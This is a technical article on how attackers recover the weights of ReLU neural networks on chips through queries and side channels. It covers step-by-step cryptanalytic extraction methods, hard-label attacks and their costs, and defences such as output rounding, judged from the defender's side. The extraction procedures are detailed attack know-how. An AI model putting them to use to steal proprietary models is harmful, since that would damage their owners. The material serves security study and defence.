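# Protecting the Weights of Neural Networks in Hardware from Theft by Queries and Side Channels

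## What is protected, from whom, and at what cost

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Engineers design its general structure. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, over many examples until most outputs are right. Here, "weights" also includes biases, which are constants the network adds during its computation. Anyone who has the structure and the weights can run the network without paying for the data, engineers or computing time used to develop it. A thief can also study a copy at leisure to find inputs that fool the original or to look for traces of private training data.

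An attacker can recover the weights of a network on a chip by sending it inputs and studying the outputs, or by measuring the chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions, timing and memory traffic while it computes. Engineers call these physical effects side channels.

### A network as arithmetic

The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Its neurons stand in layers, and each neuron takes in every value from the layer before. A neuron with three inputs computes

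z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

and passes z through an activation function. The usual choice is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which lets positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and the bias b is 0.5. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, z comes to −0.25 and the neuron outputs 0. If the second input drops from 2 to 1, z rises to 0.75 and the neuron outputs 0.75. Somewhere between lies an input at which z is exactly zero, a critical point, and the query attacks start from such points.

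A chip computes z in steps. At each step, it multiplies one input by one weight and adds the product to a running sum, an operation called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) writes this as zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢxᵢ + zᵢ, starting from zero. In the first example, the running sum is 0.5, then −1.5, then −0.75 before the chip adds the bias. These intermediate values depend on the secret weights, so they interest an attacker with a probe.

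Even a small network repeats this step many times. A network with 28-by-28-pixel input images, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and ten outputs has 25,450 weights and performs 25,408 MACs per image. Its last layer has no ReLU and produces one score for each of ten classes, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Networks for images often use convolutional layers instead, which slide a small filter across the image and reuse the same weights at each position. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) notes that a matrix product can always represent a convolution, so the underlying arithmetic is the same.

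### Where the arithmetic happens, and who holds the device

Hardware differs mainly in how many MACs it performs at once. Potluri and Koushanfar's *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") puts small processors at the serial end. A microcontroller, the cheap low-power chip in a fitness band or a sensor, executes instructions one at a time. Graphics processors (GPUs), FPGAs (chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture) and dedicated accelerators run many operations in parallel. Dedicated accelerators contain grids of MAC units, and *SoK* gives an example with 256 by 256 units all working together.

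Parallel computation in an accelerator makes physical measurement harder, because the activity of other units adds noise when an attacker tries to track a single weight. Accelerators also keep to a fixed schedule. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, note that a ReLU's running time varies with the data on some microcontrollers, whereas a dedicated circuit finishes it in a fixed number of cycles. But an accelerator's weights rarely fit on the chip, so they are stored in separate memory, and an attacker can tap the wires between the two.

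Companies put many of these chips into cameras, drones and vehicles so that the networks on them answer faster, keep working without a connection and don't send users' data to a server. Qaiss and colleagues call the processors in these products edge GPUs. Nvidia's Jetson boards are an example. The device has no interface for reading the weights, but the customer owns it and can open it, attach instruments and take as long as necessary. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical side channels, gives the example of a hospital employee who fixes a probe to a portable ultrasound machine and measures its chip's emissions. In a data centre, the network's owner is a tenant on someone else's machine, and the possible attackers are the machine's operator and the other tenants.

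### Four things called theft

Researchers use "theft" and "extraction" for outcomes that differ greatly in difficulty. The ordering below comes from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019).

A thief may only want a copy that does the task about as well as the original, even if it differs internally. Jagielski and colleagues used the victim network to label training images for such a copy. With 250 of these labels and a stock of unlabelled images, the copy reached 95.8% accuracy on a set of house-number photographs, against 97.4% for the original.

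**A copy with high label agreement** usually chooses the same class as the original, even when the original is wrong. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the two choose the same class. A high percentage can overstate the theft's success, because two networks that are each right on 90% of a test set must both be right on at least 80% of it, and so agree at least that often even if neither was copied. Agreement is also lower on inputs that don't resemble ordinary data. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies from the answers of a clothing classifier with about 90% accuracy. Even when they reused the random choices of the original's training, agreement reached only 93.7% on the test set. On random noise images it was 65.7% at best.

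**A functionally equivalent copy.** The copy gives the same output as the original on all inputs, or nearly all. Carlini and colleagues made "nearly" precise. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for x drawn from S,

Pr( |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, for example, the outputs differ by at most 0.01 with a probability of at least 99.9%. The choice of S matters as much as ε and δ, since a copy may match on photographs and fail on noise, and ε has to be judged against the size of the outputs. The definition allows for exceptions partly because it is hard to verify that two networks match on every input. Jagielski and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Carlini and colleagues instead tested a billion sampled inputs and separately computed upper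 bounds on the worst case. For a network of about 100,000 weights, their copy was never off by more than about 2⁻²⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁸.

The definition must also allow for scaling when the attacker sees only the winning class, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the winner unchanged. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) therefore counts two networks as equivalent if their scores differ only by a fixed positive factor.

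**The exact stored weights** are the numbers in the device's memory, in their original order and correct to the last bit. A chip that uses 16-bit floating point, for instance, stores 0.1 as 0.0999755859375, and a thief who wants the exact weights must recover that value. Few thieves need an exact copy, and Qaiss and colleagues found that a working copy takes orders of magnitude fewer power measurements. Adnan Siraj Rakin, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, calls exact recovery practically impossible for large networks.

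The terms for a successful extraction are not standardized, so it helps to check what a given success rate measures. Rakin uses "functional equivalence" for matching outputs on whatever inputs interest the attacker. Potluri and Koushanfar use "high fidelity" for a match on every input. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) uses "fidelity" for the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label. It reports 93.2% for an MLP with 1.7 million weights, so about one input in fifteen still gets a different class.

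### Why answers alone never fix the exact weights

An attacker who could ask a ReLU network every possible question would still not know its stored weights. The reason is that for any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 4) and feeds the next layer through a weight of 3. Multiply its incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

3 · ReLU(2x − 4) = 0.3 · ReLU(20x − 40).

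Both sides are equal for every x; for example, both are 18 at x = 5 and 0 at x = 1. Rounding on a real chip does not, in principle, reveal the original scale, because multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent and loses no precision within the format's range. A negative factor breaks the equality, since ReLU(−2x + 4) is active on the opposite side of x = 2. Query attacks therefore recover a neuron's weights up to an unknown scale (the signature) and, separately, whether that scale is positive or negative (the sign).

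The order of the neurons in a layer also can't be determined from the network's outputs. If two neurons swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms. A hidden layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orderings, and in each one, every neuron's scale can still be chosen freely.

For many networks, the answers determine the weights up to reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings in which these are the only ambiguities. It follows that the number of independent directions in which the function can vary equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, because one scale per hidden neuron is lost.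 For the small image network above, that is 25,418 out of 25,450. The theorem does not guarantee that a given trained network lies in such a region. The answers carry no information about the weights of a neuron that never becomes active, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce further ambiguities.

The existence of many networks that compute the same function gives the defender little protection, because a thief can use any of them. It does affect how to read reported weight errors. Carlini and colleagues matched up the neurons and rescaled each of them before comparing stolen weights with true ones, so the tiny errors in their paper are those that remained after this alignment. Side channels differ because the chip handles the stored numbers themselves, at their stored scale, and its emissions can depend on them.

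### What the attacker can see, choose and touch

Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of output that a network can return: the winning class alone, that class with its score, the top few classes with scores, the scores of all classes, and the raw values from which the network computes those scores. The first level is called hard-label access, and the other four, which include numbers, are called soft-label access.

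Attackers also differ in how freely they can choose inputs. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker can submit any list of real numbers and receive the full output of a 64-bit computation. An attacker has far less control over the inputs to a camera that accepts pictures only through its own lens. Cloud services usually charge by the query, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, note that providers can also monitor queries for suspicious patterns, so making more queries usually means higher fees and can raise the risk of detection.

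Most attacks on weights assume that the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers. This assumption is fairly mild, because a handful of architectures account for most deployed networks, and Horváth and colleagues conclude that an attacker can often read the architecture from the device's emissions before attacking the weights.

Attackers have varying degrees of physical access. Those in the survey by Horváth and colleagues can get close to the device, record its power use or emissions (each recording is a trace), and practise on an identical device of their own. The hardware they attack has no countermeasures, so their success provides a baseline for judging defences but does not show how well any defence works.

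Some attackers do not need physical access to the machine. Lee and colleagues describe how one user of a shared cloud FPGA can place monitoring circuits beside another user's network to sense its power use. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) also describes attacks through shared processor caches and through the delays when a GPU switches between customers. An intruder who controls the host computer's operating system may not need these methods, because the host passes data to the accelerator and the intruder can read that data on the host.

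Finally, the attacker may know the defence and redesign the attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes such an attacker, with full knowledge of the protective method. Older, unmodified attacks alone are not a serious test of a defence.

| Attacker in | Answers | Inputs | Architecture | Physical access |
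|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | full numerical output | any | known | none |
| Wu and colleagues | full numerical output | any | known, as is the defence | none |
| Coqueret and colleagues | winning class only | chosen by the attacker | known | electromagnetic traces, no practice device |
| Horváth and colleagues, for weights | not needed | known | known or extracted first | traces and an identical practice device |

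Protecting weights against theft by queries does not protect them against side channels, or vice versa. Cryptographic methods for "secure inference" hide the computation, but Carlini and colleagues stress that these methods do not guarantee anything about what the results reveal. Returning only the winning class (a "hard label") does not reduce what the chip leaks through side channels, which is why Coqueret and colleagues combine hard labels with electromagnetic traces.

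### Counting the cost

Defences can lower a network's accuracy and increase its latency, area and energy use. The accuracy change is the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points, between the protected and unprotected networks. Latency is the time from input to answer. Area is the silicon a circuit occupies or, on an FPGA, the number of logic cells, multipliers and memory blocks it uses. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a defence that doubles the running time at unchanged power doubles the energy per answer. Some defences also need more memory, and some need randomness, counted in fresh random bits per inference, from a generator that itself uses area and energy. Overhead means all of these added requirements, but not lost accuracy.

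Papers mostly report overhead as a percentage, which depends on the baseline design as well as the defence. A defence that adds two milliseconds per image has an overhead of 10% on a microcontroller that needs 20 milliseconds, but 400% on an accelerator that needs half a millisecond. Similarly, doubling the size of every MAC unit enlarges the chip by 20% if those units fill a fifth of it, and by 60% if they fill three fifths. A slow, unoptimised baseline makes any addition look smaller. Encrypting memory traffic may add almost no time on a chip that is busy calculating, but a good deal on one that is already waiting for data. Area is also hard to compare between FPGAs and custom chips, because there is no fixed rate for converting logic cells into square millimetres.

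The same overhead also matters more in some products than in others. Potluri and Koushanfar contrast a battery-powered sensor, where area and energy are scarce, with a fast-moving car that has to recognise a stop sign, where speed comes first. A defence that adds 50% to the area might be unacceptable in the sensor but barely matter in the car. The effect of lost accuracy also depends on the baseline, since a drop of one percentage point doubles the number of errors from a baseline of 99% but adds only about 3% from a baseline of 70%.

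## How queries reveal a network's weights

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces. As long as no neuron switches between passing on its sum and outputting zero, the network only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so equal steps of the input in one direction always change the output by the same amount. When a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly because the neuron's contribution to it appears or disappears. This change in slope reveals the neuron's weights, while the output stays continuous because the neuron's sum is zero at that moment.

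### Reading a neuron from a change of slope

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons without biases, and one output:

f = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The attacker, who knows the form of this expression but none of the weights, holds x₂ at −2 and varies x₁. At x₁ = 0 the output is 4 and rises by 2 per unit. At x₁ = 2 it is 14 and rises by 8 per unit. The two straight lines, 4 + 2x₁ and 8x₁ − 2, meet at x₁ = 1, where both equal 6. A query at (1, −2) returns 6, so the output has a single bend between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, at x₁ = 1. If there were several bends, the output would almost certainly not be 6, and the attacker would search a shorter interval.

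The point (1, −2) is a critical point of the first neuron, since 2x₁ + x₂ is zero there. On the side where this neuron is active, the slope is (8, 1), so the output rises by 8 per unit of x₁ and by 1 per unit of x₂. On the other side, the slope is (2, −2). The slopes differ by (6, 3), which is three times the neuron's weights (2, 1). Queries can't determine this scale factor of 3, but a copy works without it. At the critical point, 6 · 1 + 3 · (−2) + b must be zero, so the bias b is zero.

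Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, describe how attackers measure the jump without first working out both slopes. For a small step ε in a direction Δ, they compute

( f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x) ) / ε.

Whatever is the same on both sides of the bend cancels out, leaving the size of the neuron's response to Δ multiplied by an unknown constant. In the example, with ε = 0.1, the direction (1, 0) gives (6.8 + 5.8 − 12) / 0.1 = 6, and the direction (0, 1) gives 3. These are absolute values, so they don't show whether the two weights have the same sign. A third measurement along (1, 1) gives 9, the sum of 6 and 3, so the signs match. Opposite signs would have given 3. For a first-layer neuron that takes 784 pixels as input, the attacker repeats the measurement in at least 784 directions.

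### Finding the active side

The jump is the same whichever side of the bend is active. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), replacing (2, 1) with (−2, −1) in the first neuron changes f only by a term with a constant slope, and the bend stays the same. The attacker therefore learns only the signature from the bend and has to find the sign separately. A copy with the wrong sign blocks signals that the original lets through, and extracting the next layer usually fails.

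In the example, the slopes are enough to find the sign. A critical point of the second neuron gives the signature (1, −1), and the attacker can then write each slope as a mixture of the two signatures:

(8, 1) = 3 · (2, 1) + 2 · (1, −1)

(2, −2) = 0 · (2, 1) + 2 · (1, −1).

The zero shows that the first neuron is off on the second side. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, solve such equations for all neurons of a layer at once. The method works only if the layer's input can move in at least as many independent directions as the layer has neurons. The first layer of an image network usually meets this condition, but deeper layers usually don't, because the ReLUs before them have blocked some of the directions.

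For deeper layers, the same researchers devised the "neuron wiggle", a small change to the input that affects the target neuron strongly and its neighbours weakly. The attacker compares its effect on the output on either side of a critical point, where the neuron switches between active and inactive. The target's change reaches the output on the active side, but the ReLU blocks it on the inactive side. The neighbours' smaller changes also reach the output and can outweigh the target's, so a single comparison may give the wrong answer. The attacker therefore repeats the test at many of the neuron's critical points, 200 in the researchers' experiments, and takes a vote.

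### From one layer to the next

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs of a network with one fewer layer. But the attacker cannot set these values freely. None can be negative, and at a typical input about half are zero. The attacker cannot measure a weight that multiplies a zero, so a critical point in a deeper layer yields only part of a signature.

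Suppose one critical point gives (2, 4, 0, −6, 0) and another gives (1, 2, 0, 0, 5). The first two entries have the same ratio in both, 1 to 2, so the attacker concludes that both points come from one neuron. Doubling the second vector and combining it with the first gives 2, 4, −6 and 10 for four of the five weights. To find the third weight, the attacker moves along the set of the neuron's critical points until the third neuron of the previous layer switches on. The matching assumes that no two neurons in a layer have proportional weights, an assumption that some defences deliberately break. The output layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can recover its weights by solving linear equations with the answers already collected.

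### Attacks that see the scores

Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network with smooth sigmoid activations determine its weights, apart from symmetries such as the order of the neurons, but his proof gave no practical way to recover them. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published a practical method for ReLU networks in 2020, adapting techniques used to analyze ciphers, which also alternate linear and non-linear steps. They extracted a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 weights, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing.

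Their deeper targets had to be narrow because, in general, their method had to try every combination of signs in a layer. The deepest had three hidden layers, of 20, 10 and 10 neurons. Each extra neuron in a layer doubles the number of combinations, from 65,536 for 16 neurons to about 10⁷⁷ for 256. The work therefore grows exponentially, whereas under polynomial growth it would rise only as a fixed power of the network's size.

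The wiggle replaced this search with one that takes polynomial time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They started from correct signatures, which they did not extract in the same run, so they demonstrated the recovery of about 2,000 signs, not of 1.2 million weights.

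Foerster, Mullins and colleagues ran the two stages together in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-Fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) and found that signatures were harder to recover than signs. Liu and colleagues report that the attack ran for more than 36 hours on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each without recovering the fourth layer. Foerster and colleagues also found many neurons whose sign stayed uncertain however many critical points they tested, so they tried every combination of signs for those neurons.

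Liu and colleagues traced the failure in deep layers to two causes. The first is that a critical point can give too few equations to solve for the weights. If only two neurons of some earlier layer are active at that point, the signals in all later layers can vary in only two independent directions, which is not enough to determine three unknown weights. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique solution. The remedy is to take two critical points of the same neuron and keep only the solutions that fit both. This made at least 90% of the points usable.

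The second cause is confusion between layers. Critical points of a deeper neuron can produce matching partial signatures if the neurons in between stay in the same state, and the attacker then mistakes the deeper neuron for one in the target layer. To exclude these points, Liu and colleagues predict where the neuron's critical points should continue if it belongs to the target layer, and query the original network there. If the prediction fails, a neuron not yet extracted has bent the surface on which the critical points lie, so the point belongs to a deeper layer.

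They used these repairs and a combination of the two sign methods to extract trained networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons from queries alone, and presented the work at Eurocrypt 2026. The larger network has about 25,000 weights, nearly all in the first layer. They report a relative output error of at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on 73% of the input space. Beyond about that share, the error rises steeply because the output starts to depend on weights the attack missed.

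Wide layers both help and hinder extraction. In a network with layers of 256 neurons, Liu and colleagues assembled 189 candidate neurons for the fourth layer, and only three were false. But comparing critical points with one another is slow at that width, and they tested the steps separately instead of extracting the whole network. Multiple outputs may also provide useful information. *Navigating the Deep* extracts networks with a single output, while *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) extracts signatures using the several scores that a classifier returns for each query.

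### Attacks that see only the winning class

A device that returns only a class reveals where the class changes, though it gives no slopes. Suppose the device with the example network answers "low" when f is below 6, "middle" when f is between 6 and 12, and "high" when f is above 12. A binary search between a "low" input and a "middle" input finds a point where f is 6. All such points form the decision boundary between the two classes, which is a straight line within each flat piece of the network.

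The boundary bends at (1, −2), where the first neuron switches. The boundary between "middle" and "high" bends at (2, −4), where the same neuron switches again. The neuron's critical points therefore lie on the line through these two points. Its weights are perpendicular to that line, so the attacker learns the neuron's signature, a weight ratio of 2 to 1, without seeing any scores.

With 784 inputs, each corner is a surface of 782 dimensions, and two such surfaces are generally enough to determine a first-layer neuron. Describing a corner takes many queries, because the attacker must measure the direction of the boundary on both sides of it, which requires a separate binary search for almost every pixel.

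The first attack of this type, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, targeted networks with at most four hidden neurons. It handled only two classes and needed exponential time to find the signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) removed both limits. To find a neuron's sign, its attack starts at a corner and follows the boundary in both directions until it bends because a neuron in a later layer has switched. This bend tends to come sooner on the side where the target neuron is active, because signals to the later layers change faster there. The difference in speed is modest, a factor of about 1.2 on average, and in the third layer, signals to the later neurons changed faster on the active side at only 82% of the points. The attack therefore takes a vote over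 100 to 1,000 corners per neuron.

Their target was a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 weights and 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and they estimated 8.5 hours for the signs. But the experiment used information that a real attacker would not have:

- The program calculated the direction of the boundary from the model's own weights instead of by binary search.
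- For each layer, it assumed that all earlier layers were already known perfectly.
- It left out the work of sorting about a million corners by neuron, which would have taken weeks. The researchers checked afterwards that the sorting method worked.
- The sign test started with corners and boundary directions supplied in advance.

So the experiment is evidence that each step works when its inputs are exact. It cannot show whether small errors in one layer would ruin the recovery of the next, the problem that had stopped the score-based attacks.

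A later version of the paper adds an extraction from labels alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that it targets an artificial, untrained network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The weight vectors in each layer are at right angles to each other, and the biases keep each neuron active for about half of all inputs. In such a network, a walk on a neuron's inactive side reaches no point where a later neuron switches until an earlier neuron changes state, so the neuron's sign is much easier to find than in a trained network.

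### Is the cost really polynomial?

The claim that extraction is polynomial assumes that the attacker can find corners for every neuron without an enormous number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo had already disputed this in October 2025, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* A neuron that is active for every input the attacker tries never switches, so it produces no corner. The copy can leave out a neuron that is always off, since its output is zero, but an always-active neuron still feeds the next layer.

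They trained 20-layer MLPs with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). In each layer, they looked for the neuron least likely to be inactive and the one least likely to be active. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth. The number of corners they found for a neuron was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is active. A neuron with p = 0.999 therefore yields about 1/250 as many corners as one with p = 0.5.

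Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected always-active neurons to cause little trouble. They never found one in a trained network, and argued that the next layer would absorb its effect anyway, because a neuron that never switches is linear. Ito and colleagues later tested an attack that left one out. With a single always-active neuron missing from the ninth layer, using more corners reduced the error in the tenth layer's signatures only up to a point.

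Cross-layer extraction turns the absorption argument into a procedure. If x lies between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + 5) is always active and outputs x + 5. A neuron in the next layer that multiplies this output by 3 receives 3x + 15, and the 3x affects where it switches on or off. The attacker therefore solves together for the next neuron's weights on the outputs of the known neurons in the layer before it and on the outputs of the layer before that. With several always-active neurons, this reveals only mixtures of their weights, but the mixtures are enough to reproduce the output while those neurons stay active. In a test on layers with 1, 2 and 13 such neurons, the recovered mixtures matched the true weights to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

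The copy can fail on inputs that switch one of these neurons. If n neurons are each off for at most a share ε of inputs, and m neurons are each on for at most a share ε, the copy is right on at least a share 1 − (n + m)ε of inputs. With 13 neurons and an ε of one in a million, the copy is wrong on at most 13 inputs per million.

The objection is convincing for deep, plain MLPs, though the exponential trend was measured on a few trained networks and has not been proved. Cross-layer extraction avoids the exponential number of queries by producing a copy that is right on nearly all inputs instead of every input, which would be good enough for most thieves. Ito and colleagues concede that both their attack and the one they criticise are theoretical, since both assume the attacker can locate corners without error.

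Ito and colleagues removed that assumption in September 2026 with a sign test that requires neither walking along the boundary nor new queries. In the example, the slope on the active side, (8, 1), includes three times the neuron's own weights, while the slope on the other side, (2, −2), does not include them. Across many corners, the boundary's direction on the active side therefore points more strongly towards or away from the signature. The test measures this by the cosine of the angle between the direction and the signature. It corrects for distortion by earlier layers and for neurons that point in similar directions, then picks the side where the cosines spread more widely. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the test used 50 corners per neuron and got 506 of 510 signs right in the layers after the first. Walking along the boundary from the same corners got 337 right.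 Both methods had exact inputs.

The full attack used labels alone. It targeted four networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of the test inputs. The copies' labels matched the originals' on 98.5% to 100% of these inputs, which were random noise. A copy trained on a victim network's answers does badly on noise, so the result is strong evidence that the attack found the actual weights. It is weaker evidence of agreement on photographs, where neurons that noise rarely activates may matter more.

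The attack needed about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each network with six, almost all of them to collect corners. At 1,000 answers per second, the queries would take two months for each smaller network and more than three years for each larger one, although an attacker with several identical devices could divide the work among them.

The table shows how much the largest targets owe to inside information.

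| Attack | Answers | Hidden layers | Weights | Taken from inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | scores | 1 of 128 neurons | about 100,000 | nothing |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | scores | 8 of 256 | about 1.2 million | signatures |
| Liu and colleagues | scores | 8 of 8 | about 25,000 | nothing |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | class only | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | 935,370 | boundary directions, earlier layers |
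| Ito and colleagues (2026) | class only | 6 of 16 | about 14,000 | nothing |

### How deployed networks differ from the targets

All these attacks rely on sharp bends in the activation function. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect their method to work on any activation made of straight pieces, such as the leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of each negative input. They exclude smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no critical points. Many language models use smooth activations, so these attacks do not apply to them directly.

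Cryptographers have been working on this limit. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) deals with a variant of the ReLU whose slope for negative values is also a learned weight, and so also secret. At the Crypto conference in August 2026, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*. A smooth activation is therefore an unreliable defence.

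The targets above are also fully connected, while most image networks are convolutional. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their attack applies unchanged to convolutions, because these are also matrix products. Real image networks have other parts too, such as max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, and skip connections, which carry values past a layer. Their model of a network excludes skip connections. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cites two attacks on convolutional networks with max pooling, and Wu and colleagues cite others on graph networks and on attention, the mechanism at the core of language models. Attacks are quickly extending to more types of layer, but depth and size are a more durable obstacle, because image networks in common use have dozens of layers and millions of weights.

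Knowing the architecture is the easiest condition for an attacker to meet. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) removes this condition for convolutional networks.

Precision is a more serious problem for the attacker. The score-based attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic, but many edge chips calculate with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Suppose the device in the example rounds f to 16-bit floating point, in which neighbouring values near 6 are about 0.004 apart. With a step of ε = 0.001, the measurements along the two axes come out as 3.9 and 3.9 instead of 6 and 3, so the signature is wrong. A larger step would fix this in the small network, but in a large one it would soon cross the bends of other neurons. If the chip also rounds inside the network, the flat pieces become tiny staircases. Errors from one layer carry over to the next, so even 64-bit attacks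 have to refine each layer before going on. A defender can exploit this need for precision by deliberately rounding the answers.

Finally, the attacks assume that the network accepts any list of real numbers. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues drew starting points for their sign test from values between −5 and 5, although their network was trained on pixels scaled to between 0 and 1. An interface that takes ordinary image files rejects values outside that range and allows only 256 levels per pixel. The smallest change to a pixel is then about 0.004 on that scale, and a binary search along one pixel ends after eight halvings. Pictures taken by a camera also carry noise. An attacker who opens the device and feeds numbers straight to the processor avoids the camera and the file format but is still limited by the chip's number format.

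## Limiting what each answer reveals

A device calculates its scores to far more digits than most users need. Sorting photographs doesn't require the tenth decimal, but the 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov fails without it. A designer can therefore try to withhold information that a thief needs but most users don't.

### Rounding the scores

If a device rounds each score to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, its output changes in jumps instead of along straight lines. The example network from the previous section has a bend at (1, −2), where its output is 6. Along x₁, the slope is 2 before the bend and 8 after it. Moving 0.0001 to either side changes the true output to 5.9998 or 6.0008, but a device that rounds to two decimals returns 6.00 each time, which hides the bend. The 2020 attack relies on such small differences, because it detects bends by checking whether the output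 halfway between two inputs differs from the average of the outputs at the ends by more than about 10⁻⁸.

An attacker can still estimate the slope from rounded outputs by querying points farther apart. Each rounded output is off by at most 0.005, so a slope measured across a distance of 1 is off by at most 0.01, as long as no neuron switches on or off between the two points. Across a distance of 0.0002, the error could reach 50.

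Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja built an attack on this idea for a course at MIT in 2026 and described it in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*. The attack widens the measuring distance until the outputs at the two ends are at least 64 rounding steps apart, which keeps the error in the slope to about 1.5%. It then queries the midpoint to check that no neuron has switched in between. It measures the slopes in every direction at many points along a line. Where the slopes change between neighbouring points, a neuron has probably switched, and the change gives its signature. Finally, the attack groups the changes that point the same way and takes the median of each group.

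The researchers rounded to multiples of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. They ran the adapted attack on three networks with 20 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output (written 20-10-1, with 221 weights each) and three 40-20-1 networks (841 weights each). They ran the original attack on these six networks and three 10-15-15-1 networks.

| Bits | Rounding step | Relative error of the answers | 2020 attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
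|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10⁻¹⁹ | none | 8 of 9 | – |
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ | – | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The last column uses a loose standard for "succeeds", counting any copy whose average error is below half the average size of the output. The best copies at 32 bits were off by about 10⁻⁴, but at 18 bits the error ranged from 0.02 to 0.30 in repeated tests on one 20-10-1 network. The attack also needs many queries. On an 80-40-1 network with about 3,300 weights, it took 7.7 million at 32 bits and 12.2 million at 18, whereas the 2020 attack took about three million for a network with 100,000 weights and unrounded scores.

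Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding outputs to 16 bits or fewer keeps a defender safe, with an error of about five parts per million. That limit looks doubtful. They argue that the measuring distance has to span many rounding steps without crossing a bend, but at 16 bits, 64 steps change outputs of around 1 by only 0.002. Their single run on a network with two hidden layers produced a copy with an error of about 12% at 16 bits and 11% at 8, and failed only at 4. A better implementation may therefore overcome 16-bit rounding on the other networks too. Wu and colleagues also judge that limiting output precision alone does not generally prevent extraction.

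Rounding the weights protects less than rounding the outputs. A network with rounded weights computes a slightly different function, but that function still has sharp bends. The 2020 attack recovers the rounded weights, which are the ones the product uses, as easily as any others. In the MIT tests, the attack remained nearly perfect against weights rounded to 16 bits and broke down only at 8 bits.

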